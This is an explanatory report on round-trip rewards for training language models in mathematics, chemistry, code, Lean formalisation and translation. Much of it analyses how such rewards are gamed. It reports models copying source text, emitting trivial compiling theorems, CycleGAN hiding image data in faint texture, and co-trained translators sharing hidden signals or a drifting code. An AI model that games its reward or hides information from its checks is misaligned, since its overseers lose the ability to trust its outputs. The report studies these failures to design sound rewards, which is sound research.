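To test the filter, She and colleagues also trained on the unfiltered questions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on three mathematics contests rose from 35.8 to 43.1 per cent with the filter and to 39.5 per cent without it. Qwen3-4B's average rose from 77.2 to 84.7 per cent with the filter and to 79.3 per cent without it. By these figures, the filter accounts for about half of the smaller model's gain and most of the larger one's. But the filter also removes questions that the sampling models could never solve, so part of its benefit may come from more suitable difficulty rather than more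 reliable rewards.

One of their examples shows how noisy the reward can be on a hard problem. The problem describes a triangle with a circumscribed circle of radius 13 and an inscribed circle of radius 6, and asks for the product of two sides. The correct answer is 468. For triangles of this kind, the product is six times the two radii multiplied together, so a wrong answer of 108 would imply a circumscribed radius of 3. The model recovered the hidden number in 69.1 per cent of attempts when it worked backwards from 468, but never when it worked backwards from the wrong answers 108 and 312. A correct answer can therefore go unrewarded almost a third of the time, but over several attempts it still earns clearly more reward than the wrong answers.

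### Results on contest mathematics

She and colleagues reported in their August 2025 preprint that training raised Qwen3-4B's average on three contests from 77.2 to 83.6 per cent. The version they published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026 adds a harder contest, HMMT. This lowers the averages to 67.9 and 74.4, but the gain is still about 6.5 points. These are the scores before and after training. The last column converts the gains into problems, counting 40 for AMC23 and 30 for each of the others:

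| Model | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT | Extra problems solved, of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.5 → 72.5 | 20.0 → 30.0 | 20.0 → 26.7 | 13.3 → 16.7 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.0 → 90.0 | 56.7 → 63.3 | 36.7 → 40.0 | 20.0 → 26.7 | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.0 → 97.5 | 70.0 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 70.0 | 40.0 → 46.7 | 8 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 95.0 → 97.5 | 83.3 → 83.3 | 73.3 → 90.0 | 56.7 → 66.7 | 9 |

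The published averages contain a few errors. The preprint reports an average of 39.7 per cent for the smallest model after training, but its three scores average 43.1. Correcting this makes the four models' mean gain across the three contests 6.2 points, which matches She and colleagues' abstract on the conference website. The trained Qwen3-4B also scores 73.3 per cent on AIME25 in the ablation, one problem more than in the main results.

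A bigger concern is how they measured the scores. Both versions describe each score as an average over 32 attempts at every problem. On a 30-problem contest, such an average could take 961 values, only 31 of which correspond to a whole number of problems solved. Yet every one of the table's 32 scores corresponds to a whole number. They look like the results of single attempts, which would be much noisier than averages, or perhaps of a vote among the 32 attempts. The larger models' scores don't follow this pattern (DeepSeek-R1 has 79.8 per cent on AIME24, for example), so Qwen3-4B's narrow lead over an early version of DeepSeek-R1, 74.4 to 72.9, may compare two different measures.

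The training probably helped. Scores rose in 15 of the 16 comparisons and stayed the same in the other, which would be very unlikely by chance. The size of any one model's gain is less certain, because a second attempt by the same model could easily solve a few more or fewer problems.

She and colleagues also compared their reward with one based on the correct answers. They trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on the same problems with each reward, and after 600 steps both models averaged about 35 per cent. This is better evidence for the labels than the contest table, since it suggests that a reward based on hiding a number works about as well as one based on the correct answer. But they did not report a run with an uninformative reward. A base model can improve a good deal just by learning to finish its answer within the length limit, which was 8,192 tokens in this experiment, and any reward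 that favours complete answers might teach it to do that.

The same check can pick among a finished model's answers without any training. The model samples several solutions and tries the backward question eight times for each final answer, and the program selects the solution with the highest success rate. This raised Qwen3-4B's average on the two AIME contests from 68.4 to 77.7 per cent. Most of the gain came from the 2024 contest, where the score rose from 70.0 to 86.6, compared with 66.7 to 68.9 in 2025. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 33.3 points on the 2024 contest and 4.1 on the 2025 contest. Perhaps some of the older problems were in the models' training data. The paper includes no comparison with choosing the most common answer, which needs no backward attempts and often works well in mathematics.

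### Chemistry and the likelihood reward

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, keep the whole input as the target but replace the pass-or-fail check with a probability. They use SMILES, a text notation for molecules in which ethanol is CCO, and train on two pairs of tasks. In one pair, the model describes a molecule or generates a molecule from a description. In the other, it predicts the product of a reaction or works back from a product to the reactants (retrosynthesis). These tasks are only partly invertible, because a description such as "The molecule is a triglyceride" fits many molecules, and chemists can often make the same product from different reactants.

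The reward for a candidate $y$ is

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log G(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, y) + \alpha F(y)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th of the input's $L$ tokens and $G$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The first term is the average log-probability that $G$ assigns to the original input, much like the reconstruction term in dual learning. $F(y)$ is 1 if the output has a valid format and 0 otherwise. Kong and colleagues set $\alpha$ large enough that an invalid output can't outscore a valid one.

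Scoring by probability gives ambiguous outputs partial credit. If a caption fits four molecules equally well, an accurate backward model gives the right one a probability of 1/4, whose logarithm is −1.39. A caption that fits two molecules gets −0.69, and one that fits a single molecule gets 0. In the first two cases, a sampled reconstruction would be right or wrong by chance. The probability is also faster to compute, because the backward model doesn't generate anything. In a matched comparison, training took 5 hours 37 minutes, compared with 9 hours 14 minutes for RTMol, a similar method that generates each reconstruction.

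Kong and colleagues trained ChemDFM, a chemistry model, with GRPO on up to 20,000 unlabelled inputs per task:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule → caption → molecule, exact matches | 0.170 | 0.239 |
| Reactants → product → reactants, exact matches | 0.547 | 0.821 |
| Product → reactants → product, exact matches | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Captioning, BLEU on one- and two-word sequences | 0.286 | 0.447 |
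| Reaction prediction, exact matches | 0.559 | 0.601 |
| Generating a molecule from text, exact matches | 0.546 | 0.553 |
| Retrosynthesis, exact matches | 0.171 | 0.151 |

Captioning improved most, and the examples suggest why. Before training, the model described one molecule only as a natural product found in a certain plant. Afterwards it named the molecule's class and the positions of a hydroxy group and a double bond, as the reference caption does. The reward pushes the model towards outputs that determine their input, which is what users of a molecule caption want, but it would spoil a summary. The reward also does little to stop false details that don't mislead the backward model. In another example, a trained caption correctly described a triglyceride but added that it was a metabolite of a particular bacterium, which the reference doesn't mention.

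In reaction prediction, round-trip scores improved far more than task performance, as in the first dual-learning experiments on French. Results were weakest in retrosynthesis. ChemDFM's exact matches fell, though its predicted reactants became slightly more similar to the reference ones. A second model, LlaSMol, gained slightly in one table and lost slightly in another. Retrosynthesis is difficult partly because exact matching accepts only one set of reactants, and partly because products and reactants are both written in SMILES, so the model can get a good score by copying its input. When the experiment also used labelled data, removing the format check cut exact matches from 0.323 to 0.157.

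Kong and colleagues also tried yes-or-no questions, such as whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. Nobody could rebuild a molecule from the word "yes". But the backward model can still assign the molecule a higher probability under one answer than under the other, and a preference needs nothing more. If its probabilities are accurate, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(x \mid \text{yes})}{p(x \mid \text{no})} = \log\frac{p(\text{yes} \mid x)}{p(\text{no} \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})}$$

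The first term on the right is the evidence about this molecule, which is what we want. The second corrects for how common each answer is, which biases the reward towards the rarer one. Suppose 80 per cent of molecules pass into the brain and the evidence gives a particular molecule a 70 per cent chance. "Yes" is the better answer, but its odds of 2.3 to 1 are lower than the general odds of 4 to 1, so "no" earns the higher reward. In practice, LlaSMol's score rose from 0.741 to 0.757 on this question and from 0.701 to 0.713 on predicting side effects. These gains are small, but they show that a round trip can provide some signal even when the input can't be reconstructed from the output.

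### Code that does the same thing

A description of a program contains little information about its variable names or the order of its steps, so code rebuilt from the description will rarely match the original text. The rebuilt code only needs to behave the same way, so Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, judged round trips by running tests. A model described a piece of code in at most 128 characters, then wrote new code from that description. The round trip succeeded if the new code passed all the original's unit tests, which are small programs that check for expected behaviour.

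They used the method to evaluate models, not to train them. Across seven models, the round-trip score correlated at 0.96 with the share of problems solved, both on HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, and on a set of data science tasks. Tests don't prove that two programs are equivalent, but they allow differences that a text metric would penalise. In one example, the original code read the oldest item in a list, while the reconstruction removed it. The program behaved the same because the list automatically dropped its oldest item when a new one arrived.

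Text similarity was nearly useless for scoring code edits, which had no tests. Most of a file stays the same after an edit, so two Gemini models of different strength got similar BLEU scores, 72.3 and 73.7. Exact match separated them better, with scores of 5.2 and 12.9 per cent.

Allamanis and colleagues also measured how much the backward model relied on the description. They replaced the description with "TODO: Implement." and subtracted the resulting score from the normal one, calling the difference the forward lift. On HumanEval, Gemini 1.0 Pro's round trips succeeded 34.8 per cent of the time with its own descriptions and 15.2 per cent with the placeholder, a lift of 19.6 points. Some round trips presumably succeeded without a description because a function's name often indicates its purpose. For the weakest model, the lift was slightly negative.

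This control would also help in building preference pairs, because it identifies inputs that can't produce a useful label. If the backward model always succeeds without the output, good and bad descriptions get the same score. DuPO's filter removes such questions for the same reason. The control doesn't change how candidates rank, since it subtracts the same amount from each one's score.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) have since trained a model on the round trip in *BatCoder*, starting from code without documentation. The model writes several descriptions of each piece of code and rebuilds the code once from each description. The reward for the new code is its similarity to the original, measured by comparing graphs of how the parts of each program depend on one another. The reward for the description is the same similarity, multiplied by 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on the description's format.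 Both rewards update the same model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 83.5 per cent of HumanEval and 81.0 per cent of MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, on the first attempt.

Comparing graphs avoids running any code, but it can penalise a correct program that solves the problem in a different way. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing rewards for generated code on execution whenever tests or a compiler are available. However, *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026) points out that training with execution requires a compiler, a runtime and a test harness for every language. Graph similarity is therefore most attractive for rarer languages and for the large amount of code that has no tests.

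*CodeBoost* (2025) combines code execution with something close to DuPO's hidden part. It masks some lines of a program, has the model restore them, runs the completed program and compares its output with the expected one. The restored lines can differ from the originals as long as the output matches.

Round trips can also filter training data. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) translated Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, into plain English and back, then checked whether the two designs were equivalent. This selection process left 3,100 high-quality examples for reinforcement learning. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions about how code and descriptions correspond, both conversions are correct if the round trip is certain to preserve equivalence. The assumptions have to rule out errors that cancel, such as describing subtraction as "add" and then turning "add" back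 into subtraction.

### What a task needs

Kong and colleagues say the method needs a mapping that can run in both directions and a model with some initial skill in each. The results on mathematics and yes-or-no questions suggest that full inversion isn't necessary. The output only has to carry information about some part of the input that the backward model couldn't otherwise work out. Wrong outputs must also usually lead to a different reconstruction, and the width of −8 passes the check because it doesn't.

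A program must then be able to check whether a reconstruction is correct. This is easy for a hidden number and fairly easy for a molecule, since software can convert different SMILES strings for the same molecule to one standard form. Checking code requires good tests. Translation is the most invertible of these tasks but has the least dependable check, because no program can reliably determine whether two sentences mean the same thing. Arithmetic is the least invertible but has the most dependable check, which may be why hiding a single number works so well.

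The recovered part must also reflect what people want from the output. In a mathematics contest it does, because only the final answer counts. For a summary, a developer could hide a figure from the article and have the backward model restore it from the summary and the remaining text. This would reward any summary that mentioned the figure, so someone would first have to decide which facts matter, and human labellers make much the same judgement when they compare summaries. For creative writing, She and colleagues suggest, as future work, hiding the theme, style or tone that the user asked for, but a poem could easily pass such a test by stating its tone outright.

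## How can a high round-trip score reward the wrong behaviour?

A perfect round-trip score means only that the backward model recovered the input from the output. The model can also recover the input from many bad outputs, and it fails to with some good ones.

### Any reversible code scores perfectly

Suppose a forward model $F$ and a backward model $G$ translate well between English and German. Let $c$ be any reversible change to the German, such as swapping the words for "Monday" and "Tuesday" or replacing every letter with the next one in the alphabet. Now build a second pair of models that make this change on the way out and undo it on the way back:

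$$F'(x) = c(F(x)), \qquad G'(y) = G(c^{-1}(y))$$

$$G'(F'(x)) = G\big(c^{-1}(c(F(x)))\big) = G(F(x))$$

Both pairs return the same reconstruction for every input, so any metric that only compares inputs with reconstructions gives them the same score, even though the second pair names the wrong day or writes gibberish. If training adjusts both models and rewards only reconstruction, the reward does not favour German over the code.

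In practice, the models can already write German when training starts, and the penalty for diverging from a reference model discourages codes. But this penalty can be weaker than it looks. Attia and Fikri updated their reference model every 16 training steps, which slows drift but doesn't keep the model close to its starting point.

Freezing the backward model rules out most codes, because $G$ then reads German in the ordinary way and turns "Dienstag" into "Tuesday". An output gets a perfect score only if it belongs to the set $\{y : G(y) = x\}$. With a competent $G$, this set contains good translations, but it can also contain outputs like these:

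| Fault | English original | Supposed German | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied source | She missed the last train | She missed the last train | She missed the last train |
| Wrong language (Dutch) | She missed the last train | Ze miste de laatste trein | She missed the last train |
| Broken grammar | She missed the last train | Sie hat verpassen letzte Zug | She missed the last train |
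| Errors that cancel | She brought a gift | Sie brachte ein Gift ("She brought a poison") | She brought a gift |
| Word-for-word idiom | It is raining cats and dogs | Es regnet Katzen und Hunde | It is raining cats and dogs |

A good translation can also get a low score. The natural German for "I'm off work now" is "Ich habe jetzt Feierabend", but a weak backward model might split "Feierabend" into its parts and return "I have a celebration evening now".

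### Copies and wrong languages

Liu and colleagues give an English-to-Chinese example in which MetricX scored output in the wrong language highly. On a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is best, a Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase scored −3.08. A round trip would probably do no better, since a multilingual backward model can translate the Korean into English and the paraphrase is already in English.

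Language identification is the obvious defence, but their detector, GlotLID, often missed outputs that mixed two languages, even though it covers more than 1,600. Their word-alignment score rewarded such mixtures, because a copied word aligns perfectly with itself. They therefore added MaskLID, which finds passages in another language, and removed those passages before checking the language and the alignment.

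With all these safeguards in place, training raised the average rating from 57.25 to 67.03 across more than 1,400 translation directions. The ratings came from Gemini 3 Flash, which played no part in the reward. Outputs in the wrong language received the lowest possible score, so some of the gain comes from using the right language more often.

Language detectors have the most trouble with short texts and closely related languages, such as Dyula and Bambara or Bhojpuri and Hindi. If a model's output drifts from Bhojpuri towards Hindi, the detector may miss it, and the backward model will probably translate the Hindi more accurately than it would the Bhojpuri.

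A copy penalty lowers the reward when the output shares too many words with the source. It works without a detector, but it also penalises legitimate copying. A German translation of "Angela Merkel visited the Volkswagen museum in Wolfsburg" should keep most of the words, and a strict penalty would push the model to change the names. Closely related languages also share many ordinary words, so the penalty can lower the reward for correct translations between them.

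*Translation with Thought* (2026) describes a model that copied source words or wrote vague paraphrases to raise its semantic similarity score. The remedy was to add BLEU to the COMET reward. This works when BLEU compares the translation with a human reference, which a developer using round trips usually doesn't have. BLEU computed on the reconstruction would give a perfect score to a model that copied the source text instead of translating it.

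### Broken grammar and errors that cancel

When the backward model repairs bad German, the round-trip score doesn't reflect the errors. A fluency score can detect them, because a language model trained on German will assign a very low probability to "Sie hat verpassen letzte Zug". Dual learning included such a score in the reward, though with a weight of only 0.5 per cent. Attia and Fikri instead measured fluency with a separate model before and after training. Because their fluency score wasn't part of the reward, the translation model couldn't learn to exploit it.

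A fluency score can't detect a fluent mistranslation, and it tends to be higher for common phrases than for rare but accurate ones. It is also least reliable for languages with little training text.

A fluency check would not catch the mistranslation of "gift" as "Gift", the German word for poison, because the German sentence is grammatical. The correct translation, "Sie brachte ein Geschenk", may score lower on the round trip, since "Geschenk" can be translated back as "present". A preference pair based on those scores would then teach the model to write "Gift". The risk is highest when one network translates in both directions.

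It is possible to estimate how much this matters. Suppose 5 per cent of translations contain a serious error, good translations pass the round-trip check 90 per cent of the time, and bad ones pass with probability $h$. The share of passing translations that are bad is then

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.05\,h}{0.05\,h + 0.95 \times 0.9}$$

If the backward model exposes most errors and $h = 0.1$, this share is 0.6 per cent. If it reverses most of them and $h = 0.8$, the share is 4.5 per cent, only slightly below the 5 per cent without any check.

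Using an independent backward model should lower $h$. But most translation models are only partly independent of each other, because they learn from overlapping web text and may pick up the same mistakes. For Dyula or Central Aymara, a developer may struggle to find a second competent model.

### Literal translations

German speakers say "Es regnet in Strömen" for "It is raining cats and dogs". A backward model might translate this as "It is pouring", which shares two of the original's six words. The literal "Es regnet Katzen und Hunde" comes back word for word, so it gets a higher round-trip score when the score measures word overlap, even though it is the worse translation.

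A metric that compares meanings narrows the gap between the literal translation and the natural one, but it can't put the natural one ahead. The literal translation comes back as an exact match with the original, which already gets the highest possible score, so the natural one can at best tie. Round-trip scoring also favours English word order and sentence structure, because a translation that keeps them is easier to turn back into the same English.

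These examples follow from how the score works, and none of the training experiments measured how literal the translations became. Attia and Fikri suggest that round-trip rewards may sometimes have the opposite effect and produce translations that paraphrase too freely. But when the reward is the reconstruction's chrF++ score, translations seem more likely to become too literal.

A fluency score should help somewhat, because German text rarely mentions raining cats. But it has to outweigh the difference in round-trip scores, and giving it that much weight risks rewarding bland, common sentences that leave out some of the meaning.

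### Longer outputs

More detail in an output makes the input easier to rebuild from it. In the caption pairs that Bahng and colleagues show, the preferred caption is detailed and the rejected one is short and vague. They capped captions at the image generators' limit of 77 tokens, which also limited how far a model could raise its score by writing more.

In another experiment, several reward models each picked the best of 250 captions for each picture. The round-trip model's choices covered more of the picture than VQAScore's but were less accurate. ImageReward, which was trained on human labels, and VQAScore both favoured accuracy so strongly that they sometimes chose captions with much less detail.

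Other captioning research suggests what happens without a length cap. In *CapRL++* (2026), the reward is the accuracy of a model that answers multiple-choice questions from the caption without seeing the picture. As in a round trip, the caption has to convey information to a reader without the original. Without a length term, captions kept growing during training and became redundant. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) reports that rewarding only coverage led a model to repeat or reword the details that earned the most credit.

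Limits on caption length have to allow for differences between pictures. A fixed budget in that project sometimes compressed captions of complicated scenes too much, so the developers made the budget depend on the content. The new captions averaged 412 tokens, up from 257 before training. In a blind comparison of three systems on 100 pictures, five volunteers gave the new model 78 per cent of their first-place votes, so people don't always object to long captions.

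An upper limit on caption length may not be enough. In *BalCapRL* (2026), removing the length penalty made captions shorter than they were before training, possibly because the model avoided mistakes by mentioning less. The developers also needed a lower limit.

In *BalCapRL*, allowing longer captions generally raised DCScore, a measure of correct detail, but lowered results on CapArena, which compares captions head to head. In the earlier DPO results, round-trip labels beat GPT-4V labels most clearly on DeCapBench. That benchmark uses DCScore, so some of the lead may come from longer captions.

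In translation, the source gives a fair idea of how long the output should be, so a limit is easier to set. But a short addition can pass it, and chrF++ with $\beta = 2$ punishes additions lightly. Suppose a reconstruction contains everything in the original plus a quarter more text. Its recall is 1, its precision is 0.8, and its score is

$$\frac{(1+4)\times 0.8 \times 1}{4 \times 0.8 + 1} = 0.95$$

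A reconstruction that drops a fifth of the original but is otherwise correct scores 0.83. A model that is unsure of a phrase can therefore raise its score by translating it twice in different words. It could also add the English in brackets, which combines padding with copying.

### Information hidden in the output

An output can also carry information that a person looking at it would never notice. The best-known case comes from CycleGAN, a 2017 method that learns to turn one kind of picture into another without matched examples. It trains a forward and a backward network together, with a loss that penalises differences between each picture and its reconstruction. Two further networks, the discriminators, check that the outputs look like real examples of their kind.

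Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. The photographs it reconstructed from its generated maps were almost identical to the originals. This should have been impossible, because a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many different photographs fit the same map. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly in the reconstruction, although the map showed that roof as plain grey.

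The information was in variations too faint to see. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast, a fine texture appeared in regions of the map that had looked empty. They then added random noise to the maps and measured how much the reconstructions changed:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\big\lVert G(F(x) + z) - G(F(x)) \big\rVert_1$$

Here $z$ is the noise. The change was near its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise that affected neighbouring pixels together had little effect, so most of the information was in the fine texture rather than the visible roads and buildings.

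They also found that they could make the backward network produce almost any photograph they wanted by adding a faint pattern to almost any map. The pattern needed became fainter as training went on, so the backward network was becoming more sensitive to hidden signals. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the system could use such signals to meet the reconstruction requirement without learning the intended conversion.

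The discriminators served much the same purpose as a fluency score, but the maps still contained hidden information. Freezing the backward model would stop it from becoming more sensitive, but a forward model could still exploit its existing sensitivity.

Text can also carry such signals, though it has less room for them than an image with thousands of pixels. A translation with ten places where two wordings are equally acceptable can carry ten yes-or-no facts. For example, two models trained together could carry the German difference between the formal and informal "you" through English by putting a comma before "and" only when the German was formal. The English would still read normally and score well for fluency.

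The JPEG result suggests a defence. A developer could have another model paraphrase the translation before it goes to the backward model, which should remove signals that depend on exact wording. However, the paraphraser might also correct grammatical errors in the translation and so hide them from the backward model, and few languages without annotators have a good paraphraser.

### Formal statements

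Formal mathematics is a useful test because software can check part of the output. Autoformalisation means translating a statement from ordinary language into code, for example in Lean 4, a programming language for mathematics. The Lean compiler checks whether a statement is well formed and whether a proof is valid, but it can't check whether the statement expresses the intended theorem.

Shebzukhov (2026), in *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, tried round-trip rewards on this task. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned from about 75,000 pairs of English statements and Lean code. A second model learned to translate Lean into English and then stayed frozen. GRPO trained the first model on 7,700 further statements, with eight attempts at each. The reward was the cosine similarity between the sentence vectors of the original statement and its reconstruction.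 The same similarity was the main measure of success:

| Model | FineLeanCorpus, 700 unseen statements | PutnamBench, 660 competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, before fine-tuning | 0.093 | 0.034 |
| 2B, supervised training | 0.513 | 0.422 |
| 2B, supervised training and GRPO | 0.669 | 0.561 |
| 9B, supervised training | 0.585 | 0.548 |

The gains are large, but it is unclear how much the Lean code improved. In some inspected cases, the Lean code closely resembled ordinary English and the backward model repeated the original statement word for word. These cases received a perfect reward regardless of the code's quality. Shebzukhov calls this reward hacking but doesn't report how often it happened.

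On FineLeanCorpus, which also supplied the training data, GRPO created a new cluster of scores above 0.8. On PutnamBench, scores rose more evenly, and Shebzukhov reasonably considers the 0.139 gain there more trustworthy. But neither result is independent evidence, because the same frozen backward model and similarity measure produced both the reward and the test scores.

The paper also reports that the model's loss on reference Lean code rose only slightly, from 0.680 to 0.691. This suggests that the model still predicts correct code about as well as before. But this loss doesn't test the code the model writes, and the reward didn't include a compiler check.

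The average reward rose from 0.82 to 0.88 during GRPO. Yet the same starting model averaged only 0.513 in the evaluation, which used statements from the same collection. The two measurements must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, show what happens when the compiler is part of the reward. An output earns 1 if it compiles and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, judges that it matches the original problem. Otherwise it earns 0. The judge reads the Lean code and the problem together, so this is not a round trip, but it tests for the same thing. They then trained models with each check removed and tested them on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems:

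- **Without the compiler**, the model copied sentences from the problem into its answer. The judge accepted 74.66 per cent of the outputs, but only 0.27 per cent compiled and none passed both checks.
- **Without the consistency check**, the model gave the same trivial statement for every problem. All of its outputs compiled, and none matched the problem.

With both checks, 26.15 per cent of the main model's first attempts on ProofNet passed, up from 4.04 per cent before training. The training statements included ProofNet's own, but without their Lean translations. On a separate set of textbook problems, the rate rose from 2.4 to 9.6 per cent.

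The copied sentences are close to what Shebzukhov found, and a compiler would have rejected them. But a trivial output could pass both the compiler and the round trip. One of the trivial outputs was a theorem named "realPartConstantImpliesConstant" whose content was "False". It compiles because Lean accepts a placeholder instead of a proof. A backward model could use the name to reconstruct something close to a real problem about constant functions. Developers should therefore remove comments and replace names with neutral ones before translating back.

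Huang and colleagues also looked for subtler reward hacking by reviewing 100 samples from each of two models. The judge used for evaluation accepted 50.4 per cent of the trained model's compiled outputs, while human reviewers accepted 38.8 per cent. For a model from other researchers that had never trained on this reward, the rates were 37.4 and 25.0 per cent. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 points too high for both models, so training doesn't seem to have exploited the judge, though the samples are small.

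The model trained with the weaker Qwen2.5-7B as judge appeared to score higher on first attempts at the textbook problems, with 11.7 per cent against 9.6 per cent for the model trained with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. But Qwen was also the evaluator. When the models had 16 attempts at each problem, the one trained with DeepSeek-V3 did better, with 33.6 per cent against 31.3 per cent.

### Agreement between two formalisations

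Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, used a longer round trip that needs no similarity metric. They applied it to 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules:

1. A language model translates the rule into a logical formula.
2. It translates the formula back into English.
3. It translates this English into a second formula.
4. A solver, a program for checking logic, determines whether the two formulas are equivalent.

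If they aren't, a language model decides which translation step failed first, and the system redoes that step and any later ones, up to three times.

The solver's answer is exact, but it compares only the two formulas, not the original rule. Suppose a rule says that a turning driver must signal and give way to pedestrians, and the first formula leaves out the pedestrians. The English version made from that formula will also omit them, as will the second formula, and the solver will correctly report that the two formulas are equivalent. An ordinary round trip could reveal the omission because it compares the original rule with the new English version. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore call equivalence necessary but not sufficient, and they use a separate model to check whether the two English versions imply each other.

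Across both sets of rules and two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the system's repairs raised the number of passing formalisations from 258 to 378 out of 453. The separate model judged the two English versions unrelated or contradictory in 15.1 per cent of passing cases both before and after repair, so the repairs increased agreement without making it less reliable. But the system only retried translations. Training a model to raise the score would be a much more persistent search for the score's weaknesses than three retries.

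Failed checks are weak evidence of a bad formalisation. One of the researchers, without seeing the solver's verdicts, compared 25 formalisations with the original rules:

| Solver's verdict | Faithful | One detail wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 13 | 1 |
| Not equivalent | 8 | 3 |

Eight of the 11 formalisations that failed the check were faithful, so the error must have come in a later step. Calling the check "necessary" is therefore too strong in practice, because it assumes that the later translations are reliable. The difference between the two rows is also small, and a split at least this favourable would occur about one time in five even if the verdict were unrelated to faithfulness.

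If the round-trip check wrongly fails a good formalisation, preference training can treat that formalisation as the rejected output. This is less of a problem if the developer uses the check only to discard doubtful examples, although doing so also discards many good ones.

### Combining the defences

When a reward adds several scores together, a high score can make up for a low one. FormaRL instead requires an output to pass every check, and Liu and colleagues' language detector also overrides the other scores. Such checks are harder to exploit, but they provide no training signal if every attempt fails. One of Huang and colleagues' models almost never produced a correct formalisation at first, so they had to train it on 1,000 translated examples before using the reward.

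A gate that makes occasional mistakes also becomes less reliable as the number of attempts grows. Qwen2.5-7B rejected 79.68 per cent of deliberately wrong formalisations of ProofNet problems. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it rejects eight wrong attempts in a row is

$$0.7968^8 \approx 0.16$$

At least one wrong answer therefore passes the check 84 per cent of the time. GRPO samples several attempts for every input and reinforces whatever passes, so even a small gap in a check can have a large effect over thousands of steps. This may be part of why the BLEURT reward failed so quickly for Attia and Fikri.

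Some failures get past every automatic defence tried so far. If both models misunderstand a word in the same way, the output is fluent, in the right language and of normal length, and translating it back recovers the original text. Similarly, a compiler accepts a theorem that is valid but slightly different from the intended one. Signals hidden in ordinary word choices would also pass, as would a translation that is accurate but too literal or too informal for its readers.

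Defences such as Liu and colleagues' language detector and masking tool also depend on somebody noticing the fault first. A team that cannot read the language can easily spot a copied sentence, but not a wrong word in an otherwise normal sentence.

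## What happens when a model keeps training on its own feedback?

When a model scores its own translations, training changes how it scores as well as how it translates. Over several rounds, the forward and backward directions can adapt to each other until the model produces German that it translates back into the original sentence but that means something else to a German reader. Researchers measured this kind of drift in translation in 2019. Since 2025, several groups have also trained models on self-generated rewards in mathematics for long enough to see performance stop improving and then decline.

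### How two directions come to share a code

The German word "eventuell" looks like "eventually" but means "possibly". Suppose a model translates "eventually" as "eventuell" 20 per cent of the time and correctly as "schließlich" the rest of the time. When translating back into English, it makes the same mistake and turns "eventuell" into "eventually" 60 per cent of the time. "Schließlich" can also mean "finally", so it comes back as "eventually" only 50 per cent of the time. The wrong word is therefore slightly more likely to recover the original.

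A model that maximises a reward $r$, with a penalty $\beta$ for moving away from its previous version, ends each round at

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

Let $r$ be the chance that "eventually" comes back, and let $\beta$ be 0.2. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the odds that "eventuell" comes back as "eventually", while sentences containing "finally" keep "schließlich" at one half. With these invented numbers, three rounds give:

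| | "Eventually" translated as "eventuell" | "Eventuell" returned as "eventually" | Original word recovered | "Eventuell" used if the backward model is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 60% | 52% | 20% |
| Round 1 | 29% | 75% | 57% | 29% |
| Round 2 | 59% | 86% | 71% | 40% |
| Round 3 | 90% | 92% | 88% | 53% |

The round trip recovers the word far more often, but the share of correct translations falls from 80 to 10 per cent. The reward favours translations that give every English word its own German word, even where German wouldn't use a separate word.

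Collecting preference pairs only once, from a frozen model, limits this feedback. At the start, when only one of the two German words recovers the original, that word is wrong 60 per cent of the time. A fixed dataset still teaches the model this mistake, but the share stays at 60 per cent however long the model trains. If the developer collects new pairs after each round, the share rises to 75 and then 86 per cent, because the updated backward model scores them.

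Unlike random noise, such a mistake doesn't average out over many sentences. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, worked out how much label errors bend a training update, using mathematics problems:

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\,\rho_g}$$

- $R$ is the size of the sideways error, relative to the update that correct labels would give.
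- $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong labels and $B$ the number of problems in a batch.
- $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of one problem's error and one problem's correct contribution.
- $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how far the errors, and the correct contributions, of different problems point the same way.

Suppose 30 per cent of labels are wrong, the two sizes are equal, and $\rho_g$ is 0.022, as they measured in one model. If the errors are uncorrelated, $R$ falls from 0.21 with 256 problems to 0.06 with 4,096. If $\rho_e$ is 0.045, $R$ falls only from 0.45 to 0.43, so a larger batch hardly helps. In their experiments, flipping up to 30 per cent of labels at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share by a common rule destroyed it.

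### Language drift between two translators

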